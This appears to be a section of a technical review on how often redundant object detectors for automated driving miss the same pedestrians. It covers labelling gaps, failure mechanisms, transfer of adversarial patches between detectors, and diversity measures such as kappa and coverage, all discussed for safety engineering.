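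Labelling mistakes are the clearest case of training data affecting different architectures in the same way. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four public datasets, asking at least eleven people about each object. In a sample of images, the original labels omitted 13% of visible objects in COCO and 42% in KITTI. The KITTI figure includes regions that the dataset's creators had deliberately marked "don't care". Most of the missing objects were small, partly hidden or crowded together.

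Penquitt and colleagues then scored six detectors against both sets of labels. Three had trained on KITTI. The other three were open-vocabulary detectors, which accept the names of objects as text and can work on a new dataset without further training. On KITTI, the mAP changed as follows:

| Detector | Trained on KITTI? | Original labels | Completed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | Yes | 78.5 | 27.3 |
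| YOLOv8 | Yes | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Yes | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | No | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| YOLOv8-World | No | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | No | 9.3 | 9.6 |

The detectors' results group by training data, not by architecture. The three trained on KITTI have quite different designs, but all lost between 39 and 51 points. YOLOv8 and YOLOv8-World belong to the same family, yet their scores moved in opposite directions. The overall scores suggest that all three KITTI-trained detectors had learned not to detect the kinds of object that KITTI's labellers left out, but they do not prove that the three missed the same individual objects.

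Architecture diversity seems to work better against random labelling mistakes. Chan and colleagues corrupted 10% or 30% of the labels in three datasets, for instance by deleting boxes or changing classes, then trained two versions of YOLOv3 and a Faster R-CNN on the results. All three detectors and an ensemble of them got worse, but the ensemble scored on average 34% higher than the individual detectors on a measure that penalises serious confusions more heavily. Random mistakes leave plenty of correct examples of every kind of object, whereas real labellers tend to leave out the same kinds repeatedly, so any architecture has few correct examples of them to learn from.

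Architecture may not be what makes detectors' errors differ. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) compares small image classifiers and finds that two architectures of similar size make more similar errors than one architecture at different sizes. The comparison covers only two families of networks, but a designer who wants detectors to fail on different objects still has good reason to vary the training images and the people who label them, as well as the network.

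### The definition of the task

A detector is trained to find a fixed list of classes and to treat everything else as background. If the list includes people and vehicles but not ladders, two detectors trained on it will both ignore a ladder lying in the road. Changing the architecture doesn't help, because ignoring the ladder is correct under the specification they share.

Open-vocabulary detectors make it easy to add "ladder" to the list of requested categories, but someone still has to think of adding it. Longer lists can also change the results. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) examines how the set of requested categories affects what such detectors report. Its tests follow the COCO rule of counting at most 100 detections per image across all requested categories, so at very low confidence cut-offs, boxes from one category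 can displace boxes from another.

Size limits exclude objects less obviously. Suppose a specification covers only pedestrians at least 40 pixels high. In an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, a person 1.7 metres tall reaches that height at about 41 metres, which a car at 100 km/h covers in a second and a half. Any pedestrian further away is outside both detectors' specification. Such a limit can also remove most of the difficult cases from a test. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was fairly certain, their count of labels missing from COCO fell from 16,219 to 2,685.

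The rule for matching boxes to objects also affects how many misses detectors share. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, people wore a plain white pattern that wasn't designed to deceive a detector. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, YOLOv2 missed 17% of them and Faster R-CNN missed 6%. At a threshold of 0.9, which requires nearly perfect boxes, they missed 99% and 72%. With miss rates that high, the two detectors must share misses on at least 71% of people, whatever the correlation between their errors. Most of those shared misses would be people whom both detectors had found but boxed imprecisely.

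### Five ways to miss an object

Changing the architecture can remove some misses that arise inside the detector. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) traced each miss by two well-established detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, to the component that caused it. Faster R-CNN works in two stages. For a typical small image, it first picks 1,000 regions likely to contain an object, then classifies them. RetinaNet works in one stage, classifying every box in a fixed grid of about 163,000. Both then adjust the boxes to fit the objects more tightly and delete duplicates.

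Each detector can miss an object in five ways. The last two columns give each mechanism's share of misses on COCO:

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal process | No candidate region fits the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Regressor | The adjustment moves a good box off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Background classification | The classifier labels the object as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
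| Interclass classification | The classifier chooses the wrong class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Classifier calibration | A badly placed box with a higher score displaces a good one | 7.1% | 6.6% |

Proposal failures depend most obviously on the architecture. They cause Faster R-CNN to miss about 6% of all objects in COCO and RetinaNet about 2%, because RetinaNet's dense grid nearly always includes a box that fits. Regressor and calibration failures also come from steps that another design can change or leave out. Together, these three mechanisms account for 30% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 13% of RetinaNet's. The remaining misses come from the classifier, and every detector has to distinguish pedestrians from the background.

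Changing the architecture can also change the stage at which a detector misses an object without preventing the miss. RetinaNet has fewer proposal failures, but it labels about 25% of all objects as background, compared with 17% for Faster R-CNN, and misses more objects overall. One detector might fail to propose a person in dark clothes against a dark wall, while the other proposes the person but rejects them at the classifier. Miller and colleagues would count two different mechanisms, but both detectors would still miss the person. Their figures give each detector's misses separately, so they cannot show how often this happens.

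The type of scene affected both detectors in similar ways. When a robot photographed objects from unusual angles, the share of misses due to confusion between classes was higher than on COCO by 44 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and 55 for RetinaNet. Miller and colleagues suspect the cause was a lack of training images from those angles. In underground tunnels, background classification caused 83% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 95% of RetinaNet's. Using a larger backbone barely changed the mix of failure mechanisms on COCO.

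The five categories apply to detectors that start from a grid of boxes. DETR, a newer design based on transformer networks, needs neither the grid nor the step that deletes duplicate detections, so it avoids some of these failures. It still has to separate objects from background.

### After detection

Most detectors place several boxes around each object and then delete the duplicates. The usual method, non-maximum suppression, keeps the most confident box and removes any other box of the same class whose overlap with it exceeds a threshold, typically an IoU of 0.5. If one pedestrian stands partly behind another and their correct boxes have an IoU of 0.6, the method deletes one of the boxes even if the detector found both people.

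Two detectors that use non-maximum suppression can both miss a pedestrian who overlaps another in the image, because each may delete the second pedestrian's box as a duplicate. Pairing one of them with DETR, or with a recent YOLO version that also omits this step, removes the problem from one channel. But if the voter then merges boxes from both channels by the same overlap rule, it may delete the second pedestrian's box again.

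Confidence cut-offs can also make different detectors miss the same objects. If an engineer sets both detectors' cut-offs using the same clear daytime images, to keep false alarms rare, the cut-offs may be too strict for faint pedestrians at night. Both detectors may then produce a suitable box and discard it for low confidence. Lowering the cut-offs can recover these boxes.

Tracking software links detections from one video frame to the next. It can bridge a short gap, but a long run of misses may make it drop the object, and many trackers wait for several detections in a row before reporting a new object. Huang and colleagues tested trackers on people wearing a pattern designed to hide them from a detector. The longest gap grew from 10 frames to 74 with DeepSORT and from 8 to 47 with ByteTrack, both of which rely on a detector's boxes. It grew only from 6 to 8 with SiamRPN++, which follows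 an object's appearance without running a detector. Such a tracker still needs something to locate the object first.

A fault in the voter, the computer or the clock can make both channels fail even when both detectors work perfectly. If they run on one processor, an overload can delay both sets of results. If the camera software freezes and keeps supplying an old frame, neither detector can report a pedestrian who has since stepped into the road. If a clock error makes the voter compare boxes from different moments, boxes for a fast-moving cyclist may no longer overlap, and an "all" rule will reject them. Using different neural networks does not prevent these failures, but separate hardware and checks on the age of each image can help.

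### An attacker as a common cause

An attacker can also cause shared failures deliberately, for example with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that makes a detector miss the person wearing it. A patch made against one detector often works against others, although how well it works varies enormously.

Huang and colleagues measured this between several YOLO versions, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, a variant of DETR. All their detectors had trained on COCO. The success rate is the share of cases in which the detector missed the person:

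| Patch made against | Tested on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A YOLO version | Another YOLO version | Up to 87% |
| A YOLO version | Faster R-CNN | 4–30% |
| A YOLO version | Deformable DETR | 16–62% |
| Deformable DETR | A YOLO version | 74–75% |

An engineer should not treat 30% as a limit, even though the 4–30% range seems to favour pairing YOLO with Faster R-CNN. In a separate test, a patch made against YOLOv2 defeated Faster R-CNN 79% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with that range. Plain and random patterns made Faster R-CNN miss about 6% of people in the same test, so the bottom of the range means no transfer at all.

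Belonging to the same family doesn't reliably predict whether detectors will fail together either. Huang and colleagues' YOLOv2 patch made small versions of YOLOv8 and YOLOv10 miss about a third of people, but YOLOv12 missed only 8%. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) finds that camouflage patterns transferred between YOLO architectures cut average precision by a mean of about 37%.

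How diverse two detectors appear can depend on which one an attack was made against. With patches made against YOLO, Deformable DETR still detected the person in at least 38% of cases, and often in far more, but YOLO failed about three times out of four on patches made against Deformable DETR. A single error correlation can't show this difference because it treats the two detectors symmetrically, whereas an attacker can choose the more damaging target.

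Huang and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to differences in how the detectors produce boxes and in how developers train them. It may also arise partly because some detectors are easier to defeat. The plain white pattern caused three times as many misses in YOLOv2 as in Faster R-CNN. Even a very different second detector can offer little protection if it is weak, because almost any effective patch will defeat it.

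Results from other studies differ on how much protection a change of architecture gives. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches made for other models lowered the mAP of five detectors by only 3 to 4 points. Adding natural image noise to the patched images lowered every detector's mAP by another 13 to 18 points, so noise was the more damaging common cause. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) found much stronger transfer in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*. They set each detector's score without a patch to 100%, and every combination of eight detectors scored below 45% with a patch. For YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, the score was 44% in one direction and 1% in the other, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which direction is which.

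Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, attacked detectors with faint changes to whole images instead of patches. Across three standard attack methods, changes made against DETR did 51–71% as much damage to Faster R-CNN as to DETR on COCO, and 72–106% as much on KITTI. Nazeri et al. call this transfer limited and suggest that an ensemble of different models may help. Some benefit is plausible, but more than half the damage carried over.

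An attacker can also optimise one patch against several detectors at once instead of relying on chance transfer. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised a patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. Compared with a plain grey patch, it lowered mAP on COCO from 59 to 24 for YOLOv5 and from 47 to 29 for Faster R-CNN. It also lowered the mAP of SSD, which was not used to make the patch, from 57 to 32. When YOLOv5 was the detector left out, its mAP fell to 28, and when Faster R-CNN was left out, its mAP fell to 34. These scores do not measure how often the detectors miss the same object, but they show that a single patch can reduce the accuracy of three different designs.

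A correlation estimated from ordinary images doesn't measure how the detectors behave when such a patch appears, because the estimate is an average over test images that don't contain one. In terms of the difficulty function, θ_A θ_B can have a tiny average over everyday traffic and still be close to 1 for certain images. Those images almost never occur by chance, but an attacker looks for them.

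Suppose a pair of detectors normally misses the same pedestrian once in 100 million cases, and an adversarial patch makes both miss the pedestrian half the time. The shared-miss rate doubles if the patch appears in just one case in 50 million. Random test driving would almost certainly never encounter it, and its past frequency is a poor guide to its future frequency because the attacker decides when and where to use it. Testing with known patches gives some evidence about those patches, but an attacker with access to both detectors, or to similar ones, can optimise a new patch against the pair.

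## How much the errors of detectors on the same image overlap

Two detectors can miss the same object even when nobody attacks them. Four counts over a set of labelled objects show how often this happens on ordinary images: the objects that both detectors found, those that only the first found, those that only the second found, and those that neither found. The last count divided by the total is the shared-miss rate, and all four together give the error correlation. Most papers instead publish one score per detector, so the overlap usually has to be worked out indirectly.

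### What counts as one shared miss

The same recording can give different shared-miss rates depending on whether the tester counts frames or pedestrians. Suppose 100 pedestrians each appear in 60 video frames, and both detectors miss the pedestrian in 120 of the 6,000 frames, a shared-miss rate of 2% per frame. Those 120 frames could all come from two pedestrians whom both detectors missed in every frame, or they could be one or two frames from each pedestrian's track, gaps that a tracker would bridge. If the tester counts only pedestrians missed in every frame, the rate is 2% in the first case and zero in the second.

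Weast asks whether a sensor that identifies an object in 59 out of 60 frames has failed at all. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) shows detectors missing a different person in each of several nearly identical images. For braking, it is natural to count failures per encounter rather than per frame. A pair of detectors fails if neither reports the pedestrian in time to stop.

Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, come close to measuring this overlap by counting collisions in CARLA, a driving simulator. They ran two or three versions of the YOLOv5 detector on the same input and damaged some of them by randomly changing their parameters. Under majority voting, three detectors could tolerate one damaged member. Because the damage was artificial, the collisions are not evidence of how often undamaged detectors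 miss the same object.

Benchmarks also differ in their matching rules. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that the KITTI benchmark requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars, while nuScenes, another street-scene dataset, matches a detection to an object by the distance between their centres. Two detectors that both place their boxes slightly wrong can therefore both be counted as missing an object under one rule and as detecting it under the other.

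The choice of which objects to count can affect the measured overlap more than any of this. Suppose two detectors each miss 4% of 1,000 nearby pedestrians, independently, so that they share 1.6 misses on average. Then add 100 people too far away for either detector to find. Each detector's miss rate rises to 12.7%, the shared-miss rate rises to 9.2%, nearly six times the product of the two miss rates, and the error correlation rises from 0 to 0.69. If the distant people don't matter to how the car should drive, this correlation is weak evidence about safety.

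Leaving objects out of the evaluation can instead hide shared misses. Pedestrian benchmarks often score only a "reasonable" subset, chosen by simple criteria. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) shows that this subset can exclude a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car. Excluding the hardest cases this way also removes many of the misses that detectors have in common.

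Missing labels also hide shared misses, and correcting the labels only partly fixes this. In a sample of 600 KITTI images, Penquitt and colleagues found that their corrected labels still omitted 11.6% of objects. If both detectors find an unlabelled pedestrian, the test records a false alarm for each.

### Kappa, coverage and certainty

Two good detectors agree most of the time even if their errors are independent. If each misses 4% of pedestrians, they will both be right 92.16% of the time and both wrong 0.16% of the time, so they agree on 92.3% of pedestrians by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare the answers of two raters:

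κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two detectors agree beyond chance, where agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. Geirhos and colleagues call it error consistency. It is 0 if the errors overlap only as much as chance predicts and 1 if they coincide completely. If each detector misses 4% of pedestrians and both miss the same 1%, they agree on 94%. Independent errors would give 92.32% agreement, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232), or about 0.22.

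That is also their error correlation, because kappa and ρ are equal whenever the two error rates are. When the rates differ, kappa is closer to zero. If one detector misses 1% of objects, the other misses 4%, and the weaker misses everything that the stronger does, ρ is 0.49 but kappa is only 0.39. A reader who wants the shared-miss rate should therefore not put a kappa into the formula for ρ. The right conversion is

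P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + κ(p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂)/2

Kappa compares two detectors at a time. For larger groups, Nagao and Machida define two measures, called coverage (Cov_OD) and certainty (Cer_OD). For each image they list all the real objects and all the false alarms, and then calculate

Cov_OD = 1 − average over images of (errors that all detectors make / length of the list)

Cer_OD = 1 − average over images of (errors that at least one detector makes / length of the list)

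An image with an empty list counts as free of errors. In the paper's example, an image shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, one of them finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Coverage is 2/3 because two of the three objects were found by at least one detector, and certainty is 1/3 because only the person was found by both. An older version of the measures treats the whole image as one test and gives zero for both coverage and certainty, since neither detector got everything right.

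Coverage can rise when a detector makes an extra mistake. Suppose one of the two detectors also reports a car that isn't there. The list now has four entries, and only the dog is an error that both detectors make, so coverage rises from 2/3 to 3/4. This happens because coverage is the accuracy of a perfect voter that always knows which detector to believe, and such a voter could reject the car because the other detector didn't report it. But the "any" rule would accept the car, and an "all" rule that rejects it would also lose the bicycle.

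### Seven detectors in a simulator

Nagao and Machida's experiment, published in October 2026, gives the most direct figures for detectors that share an image. They mounted five cameras on a simulated car in CARLA, one in the centre and the others 30 or 60 cm to either side, and recorded 2,000 images from each during a drive through one virtual town. The simulator supplied the true position of every object.

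They used the images in two ways. In one set-up, up to five detectors processed the picture from the central camera: YOLOv8n, RT-DETR, RetinaNet, FCOS and SSD, added in that order. In the other, YOLOv8n processed the pictures from up to five cameras. With all five channels, coverage reached 0.956 for the different detectors and 0.903 for the different cameras. Subtracting coverage from 1 gives the share of errors common to all channels:

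| Channels | Different detectors, one image: all err | One detector, shifted cameras: all err |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 9.7% |

For these channels, adding a detector with a different algorithm halved the shared errors, while adding a second camera of the same kind a short distance away removed only a fifth of them.

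Each added detector got a smaller share of the remaining items right than the one before, and that share fell faster than it would if the detectors failed independently. RT-DETR was wrong on about 49% of the items that YOLOv8n got wrong. RetinaNet was wrong on about 71% of the items both of those got wrong, and FCOS on 74% of the remainder. SSD, the weakest of the five, was wrong on 88% of what was left after that, although it is wrong on only a little over a fifth of the whole test. If five detectors each erred independently on a fifth of items, all five would be wrong together on 0.03% of them. The measured rate is more than a hundred times higher.

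Certainty fell from 0.806 for one detector to 0.628 for five. An "all" rule would therefore approve only about 63% of items without dispute.

### Comparing the shared errors with the product

Nagao and Machida do not compare shared errors with the product of the separate error rates, but their tables allow an approximate calculation. For a pair, let s be the share of items on which both detectors err (1 − Cov_OD) and u the share on which at least one errs (1 − Cer_OD). Adding s and u counts each item once for every detector that got it wrong, so

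e₁ + e₂ = s + u

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates. Two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, so e₁e₂ is at most ((s + u)/2)². Assuming equal rates therefore gives the smallest excess over independence, and the smallest correlation, that fits the published figures.

For YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, s is 0.0959 and u is 0.2745. The average error rate is 18.5%, and the product is at most 3.4%. The pair actually shares 9.6%, or 2.8 times as much, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41. The same calculation for other pairs gives:

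| Pair | Both err | Product, at most | Ratio, at least | Correlation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n on two cameras 30 cm apart | 15.5% | 3.8% | 4.1 | 0.75 |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 3.6% | 4.1 | 0.72 |
| YOLOv8n and SSD | 15.3% | 4.6% | 3.3 | 0.64 |
| YOLOv8n and RetinaNet | 10.0% | 2.9% | 3.5 | 0.51 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% | 2.8 | 0.41 |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 7.8% | 3.0% | 2.6 | 0.33 |
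| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% | 1.8 | 0.20 |

Nagao and Machida added YOLOv5n and YOLOv11n to the original five detectors and tested all 21 pairs of the seven. By this calculation, the correlations between their errors range from 0.20 for FCOS and SSD to 0.72 for YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, so no pair is close to independent.

Nagao and Machida conclude that detectors with different architectures overlap less, and the figures mostly support this. The three pairs within the YOLO family have the highest correlations, at about 0.7. But the next three highest, at 0.57 to 0.64, are all between SSD and a YOLO model, although SSD belongs to a different family. SSD and YOLOv5n also have the lowest coverage of all 21 pairs, including those within the YOLO family. FCOS has a fairly low correlation with every other detector. An engineer who knew only that two detectors had different names and designs could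 not have predicted whether their correlation would be fairly high, as with SSD and YOLO, or fairly low, as with FCOS.

The errors may overlap partly because the YOLO versions in the test are the smallest in their series, and small or old detectors may miss the same small, distant objects. *Detect2Rank* (2014) similarly found that small objects remained mostly undetected even when three detectors from an earlier generation were combined.

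Several features of the measures make these figures rough:

- Coverage mixes misses with false alarms. If the detectors mostly raise different false alarms, the correlation between their misses alone is higher than the table shows.
- Each image has equal weight, whether it contains one object or twenty, and images with an empty list count as successes for everyone. If a quarter of the images were empty, the ratio for YOLOv8n and RT-DETR would fall from 2.8 to about 2.1, and the correlation from 0.41 to 0.36.
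- The list of items changes from pair to pair, because each detector adds its own false alarms to it. Small differences between pairs mean little.
- All the images come from one simulated town. Successive frames of a drive resemble each other, so 2,000 images contain far fewer than 2,000 independent tests.

Moving the camera 30 cm sideways lowered YOLOv8n's mAP from 0.522 to 0.394 or 0.385, depending on the side, when Nagao and Machida scored it against the objects visible from the centre. The change in viewpoint alone could cause much of this drop. A 30 cm shift moves the image of a pedestrian 50 cm wide by 60% of the pedestrian's width at any distance, which leaves an IoU of 0.25 with the original box. Yet judging by the coverage and certainty figures, the shifted camera erred about as often as the central one. Displaced boxes apparently lower mAP more than they affect those figures, and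 the two-camera correlation of 0.75 depends on the more lenient scoring.

### Choosing detectors that complement each other

An engineer who can measure coverage can pick the pair of detectors with the highest coverage. Nagao and Machida also offer a rule for adding a third detector, which is to choose the one that has low certainty in combination with each of the first two. Their example starts from FCOS and SSD, the pair with the highest coverage. Adding RT-DETR raises coverage to 0.947, while adding YOLOv11n raises it to 0.941. This fits the rule, since RT-DETR has lower certainty than YOLOv11n with both FCOS and SSD.

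The rule fails for another candidate in the same table. When paired with either FCOS or SSD, YOLOv5n has lower certainty than YOLOv11n, but adding it to the two gives a coverage of only 0.937. Low certainty can mean that a detector is right about different objects, or just that it is wrong more often. Measuring the trio's coverage directly avoids this ambiguity and needs no extra data.

Coverage also predicts benchmark scores only loosely. Across the 35 possible trios, its correlation with mAP was 0.72 under the "any" rule and 0.41 under the "all" rule. With the shifted cameras, going from one camera to five raised coverage from 0.806 to 0.903 but cut mAP under the "any" rule from 0.522 to 0.387.

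### Training networks to fail differently

Five years earlier, Gottschalk and colleagues had asked what makes the errors of two networks overlap, and whether training could prevent it. They used small image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture, and tested them on handwritten letters from EMNIST and on CIFAR10's colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The two networks in each pair could have the same or different training images, architectures and methods of setting their initial weights, and each of the eight combinations was trained ten times.

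Only the training images made a noticeable difference:

| Training images | EMNIST: correlation | EMNIST: accuracy | CIFAR10: correlation | CIFAR10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.71 | 91% | 0.73–0.74 | 72% |
| Different | 0.57–0.58 | 90% | 0.65–0.66 | 66% |

Within each row, changing the architecture or the initial weights moved the correlation by 0.01 at most. Statistical tests rejected independence in every case.

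Separate training data lowered the correlation but did not make the pairs safer, because the individual networks also became less accurate and the shared-failure rate did not fall. Calculated from the published averages, the share of letters that both EMNIST networks misclassified was about 6.5% whether or not they had trained on the same images. On CIFAR10, shared failures rose from about 22% to 26% with separate data.

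Gottschalk and colleagues checked whether varying difficulty could explain the correlation. They sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how unsure the two networks were, and calculated the correlation within each group. It dropped to between 0.23 and 0.45 among the most uncertain images. It was close to 1 among the least uncertain, where errors were rare but nearly always shared by both networks. Some of these errors may involve badly written or wrongly labelled letters that any sensible reader would "misread". Disagreement between the networks can therefore warn of errors on the most uncertain images, but almost never on the least uncertain ones.

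Next they tried to reduce the dependence by adding a penalty during training. Whenever one network gave a wrong answer, the penalty discouraged the other from assigning probability to that answer. With a moderate penalty, the correlation on EMNIST fell to about 0.5, and the accuracy of the pair's averaged answer rose by almost one percentage point from about 93.5%. With the strongest penalty, the correlation fell below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

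That trade is bad even if the only goal is to reduce shared errors. Two networks that are each wrong on 28% of letters would both be wrong on 7.8% of them if their errors were completely independent. The original pair, whose errors were highly correlated, were both wrong on only 6.5%.

Groups of five networks gave a similar result. With ordinary training, all five misclassified the same letter about 4% of the time. If their errors were independent, this would happen a few times in a million. A moderate penalty reduced the rate to about 3%. A penalty ten times stronger raised it to 7%, and the accuracy of one of the five networks fell to 39%. Another penalty, applied directly to the correlation, made it negative but improved the group even less.

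The penalty would work differently in a pair of detectors. A classifier can avoid repeating another's mistake by making a new one, such as reading an "O" as a "Q" instead of a "D". If one detector misses a pedestrian, the other can avoid the same error only by finding the pedestrian. The penalty would therefore give extra weight in training to the objects the first detector missed. This is a reasonable way to build a second channel, though it may produce more false alarms.

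### Looking from another angle

Among the methods that didn't degrade the networks, changing the input gave Gottschalk and colleagues the lowest correlations between errors. They rotated three-dimensional models of handwritten digits by multiples of 20 degrees and gave each of five networks a flat picture from a different angle. The average correlation was about 0.25.

Most of these views were hard to read, and each network was right on only 70% to 82% of digits. All five were wrong on about 3% of digits, slightly less than the rate for the five letter networks that shared one picture, even though each of those was right 91% of the time. The 3% rate is roughly thirty times the 0.09% expected if the errors were independent. The penalty for shared errors gave no further improvement here.

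Nagao and Machida's shifted cameras had nearly the same view, so their correlation of about 0.75 does not necessarily contradict this. Two cameras 30 cm apart view a pedestrian 20 metres away from angles that differ by less than one degree, so both record the same side of the person, past the same parked van. A second camera at the roadside or on another vehicle would be closer to the digit experiment.

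Gottschalk and colleagues stress that rotated digits are a toy version of sensor diversity and that their findings do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar. They also calculate how small the correlation between errors must be for redundancy to make testing practical, and the correlations in all their experiments are well above that threshold.

### Whether architecture matters

Architecture hardly mattered in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments, but in Nagao and Machida's simulator experiments, some pairs with different architectures had less than half the correlation of pairs within the YOLO family. Other pairs, such as YOLOv8n and SSD, were almost as correlated as those within the family. The most likely reason architecture could matter more in the simulator is that the architectures differed more. Gottschalk and colleagues only added one layer to their first architecture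 to make the second, whereas FCOS and YOLOv8n differ in how they propose boxes, how they score them and how large the network is. Developers usually train different detectors differently too, so some of the benefit in the simulator may come from training methods instead of architecture.

Geirhos and colleagues tested the effect of architecture more thoroughly, using classifiers. They gave the same unusual pictures to sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, which analyze images by combining small local patterns, and calculated kappa for every pair. On 160 line drawings, networks from the same family had somewhat more similar errors than networks from different families, but the similarity was high for all pairs. The pair with the highest kappa, 0.793, was DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which come from different families, have 121 and 18 layers, and connect those layers differently.

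Geirhos and colleagues compared the errors of networks with those of people. On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.331. ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, had a kappa of 0.711 with each other but less than 0.07 with people. The two networks thus made more similar errors than two people did, although they are supposed to work on different principles. Geirhos and colleagues warn that ensembles of such networks may help less than their designers hope.

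All sixteen networks were trained on ImageNet, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of convolution from that of the training images. Newer families of networks at least differ more in how they process an image. Vision transformers divide it into patches and compare every patch with every other from the first layer, whereas convolutional networks start with small neighbourhoods of pixels.

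*Exploring Diversity in Neural Architectures for Safety* (Filipiuk and Singh, 2022) compared two transformers, two convolutional networks and two MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolutions nor comparisons between patches. The study averaged the outputs of each pair of models and tested the pairs on ImageNet pictures with artificial blur, noise, weather effects and other corruptions. Pairs of one transformer and one convolutional network lost the least accuracy overall.

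The individual results suggest why, since transformers performed better under heavy blur and convolutional networks performed better under low contrast. In Littlewood and Miller's model, this means the two types have different difficulty functions. On clean images, a medium-sized convolutional network improved more when combined with a transformer than with a larger convolutional network, even though the transformer was less accurate than the larger network.

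### Diverse or merely bad

Filipiuk and Singh also found that networks can score higher on measures of diversity because they perform poorly. MLP-Mixers scored as the most diverse partners on every measure, including kappa. Under heavy blur, they got 30% to 40% of images wrong that the other networks got right, so most of their measured diversity consisted of extra mistakes. Pairing them with a better network sometimes helped, but the measures did not predict when. Filipiuk and Singh recommend relying on these measures only when the partners are about equally accurate.

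A larger study had less favourable results for mixing architectures. In *Assessing the Impact of Diversity on the Resilience of Deep Learning Ensembles*, Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) built all 364 trios from fourteen classifiers. They compared each trio with its best member on clean images and on images covered with lines, water drops and other patterns. When the members' outputs were averaged, some trios did better than their best member and others did worse, but under majority voting most did worse. The members' average accuracy predicted the benefit of combining them better than their level of disagreement did.

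The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Filipiuk and Singh's best pairs joined two strong networks, while Rosales and colleagues tried every combination, including many in which two weaker networks could outvote a stronger one. Rosales and colleagues also found that networks with different architectures produced more varied predictions than three copies of ResNet-50 trained with a penalty for agreeing. This finding supports Nagao and Machida's result over the earlier, smaller experiments.

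The comparison with the best member is also less of a concern for a pair of detectors under the "any" rule, because a weak partner adds false alarms but no misses.

These corruption tests are dated because many current models train on huge collections of web images, which already include plenty of blurred and noisy pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that the older benchmark no longer presents such models with anything unfamiliar, and they offer six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. One large model scored 99.8% on clean images but 45% on mosaics and 25% on pictures covered with image patches. After further training on the distortions, it scored 81% and 67%.

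The improvement shows that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to recognise most of the objects. The original failures came from what the model had learned, so in principle a second model with different training could have caught them. But two models trained on the same web images would both lack training on the mosaics, whatever their architectures.

### From classifiers to detectors

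Classifier experiments are relevant to detection because a detector also has to classify. Miller and colleagues found that classifier mistakes caused most of the misses in both detectors they studied. The main findings about classifiers should therefore also hold for detectors: errors overlap far more than chance predicts, similar training increases the overlap, and a weak model can look diverse without being useful.

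The correlations measured between classifiers should not carry over to detectors. A classifier receives a picture of one object and must choose a label, so it cannot overlook the object or report one that isn't there. Its usual equivalent of a miss is choosing the wrong class, which is a minor cause of misses in detection. Detectors also share steps that classifiers don't have, such as removing overlapping boxes, and these could raise the correlation between their errors. The experiments with letters and digits used tiny networks with error rates of around 10% or more, so their results are weak evidence of how correlated the errors would be between two detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 10,000.

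### Signs of overlap on real roads

Studies of real traffic rarely count the misses that two camera detectors share, but several show that different detectors have difficulty with the same things. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) examined which conditions are associated with missed pedestrians in nuScenes. The results were nearly the same for all the camera detectors, which performed much worse when pedestrians were partly hidden. The lidar detectors differed more from one another.

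*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested how body position affects pedestrian detection, using detectors of several designs, all trained on the CityPersons dataset. The detectors had the most trouble when something like a low wall or a parked car hid the pedestrian's legs. Every detector also missed people standing with their legs together significantly more often than people in mid-stride, and people seen from the side were harder to detect than people facing towards or away from the camera. A person seen from the side is often crossing the road, and a person standing still at the kerb may be about to cross. If two such detectors run side by side, they will probably both miss these people disproportionately often.

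Detectors with the same weak spots are more likely to miss the same objects, but we can't tell from the weak spots alone how many misses they share. Two detectors that each miss 30% of people seen from the side could still miss different people.

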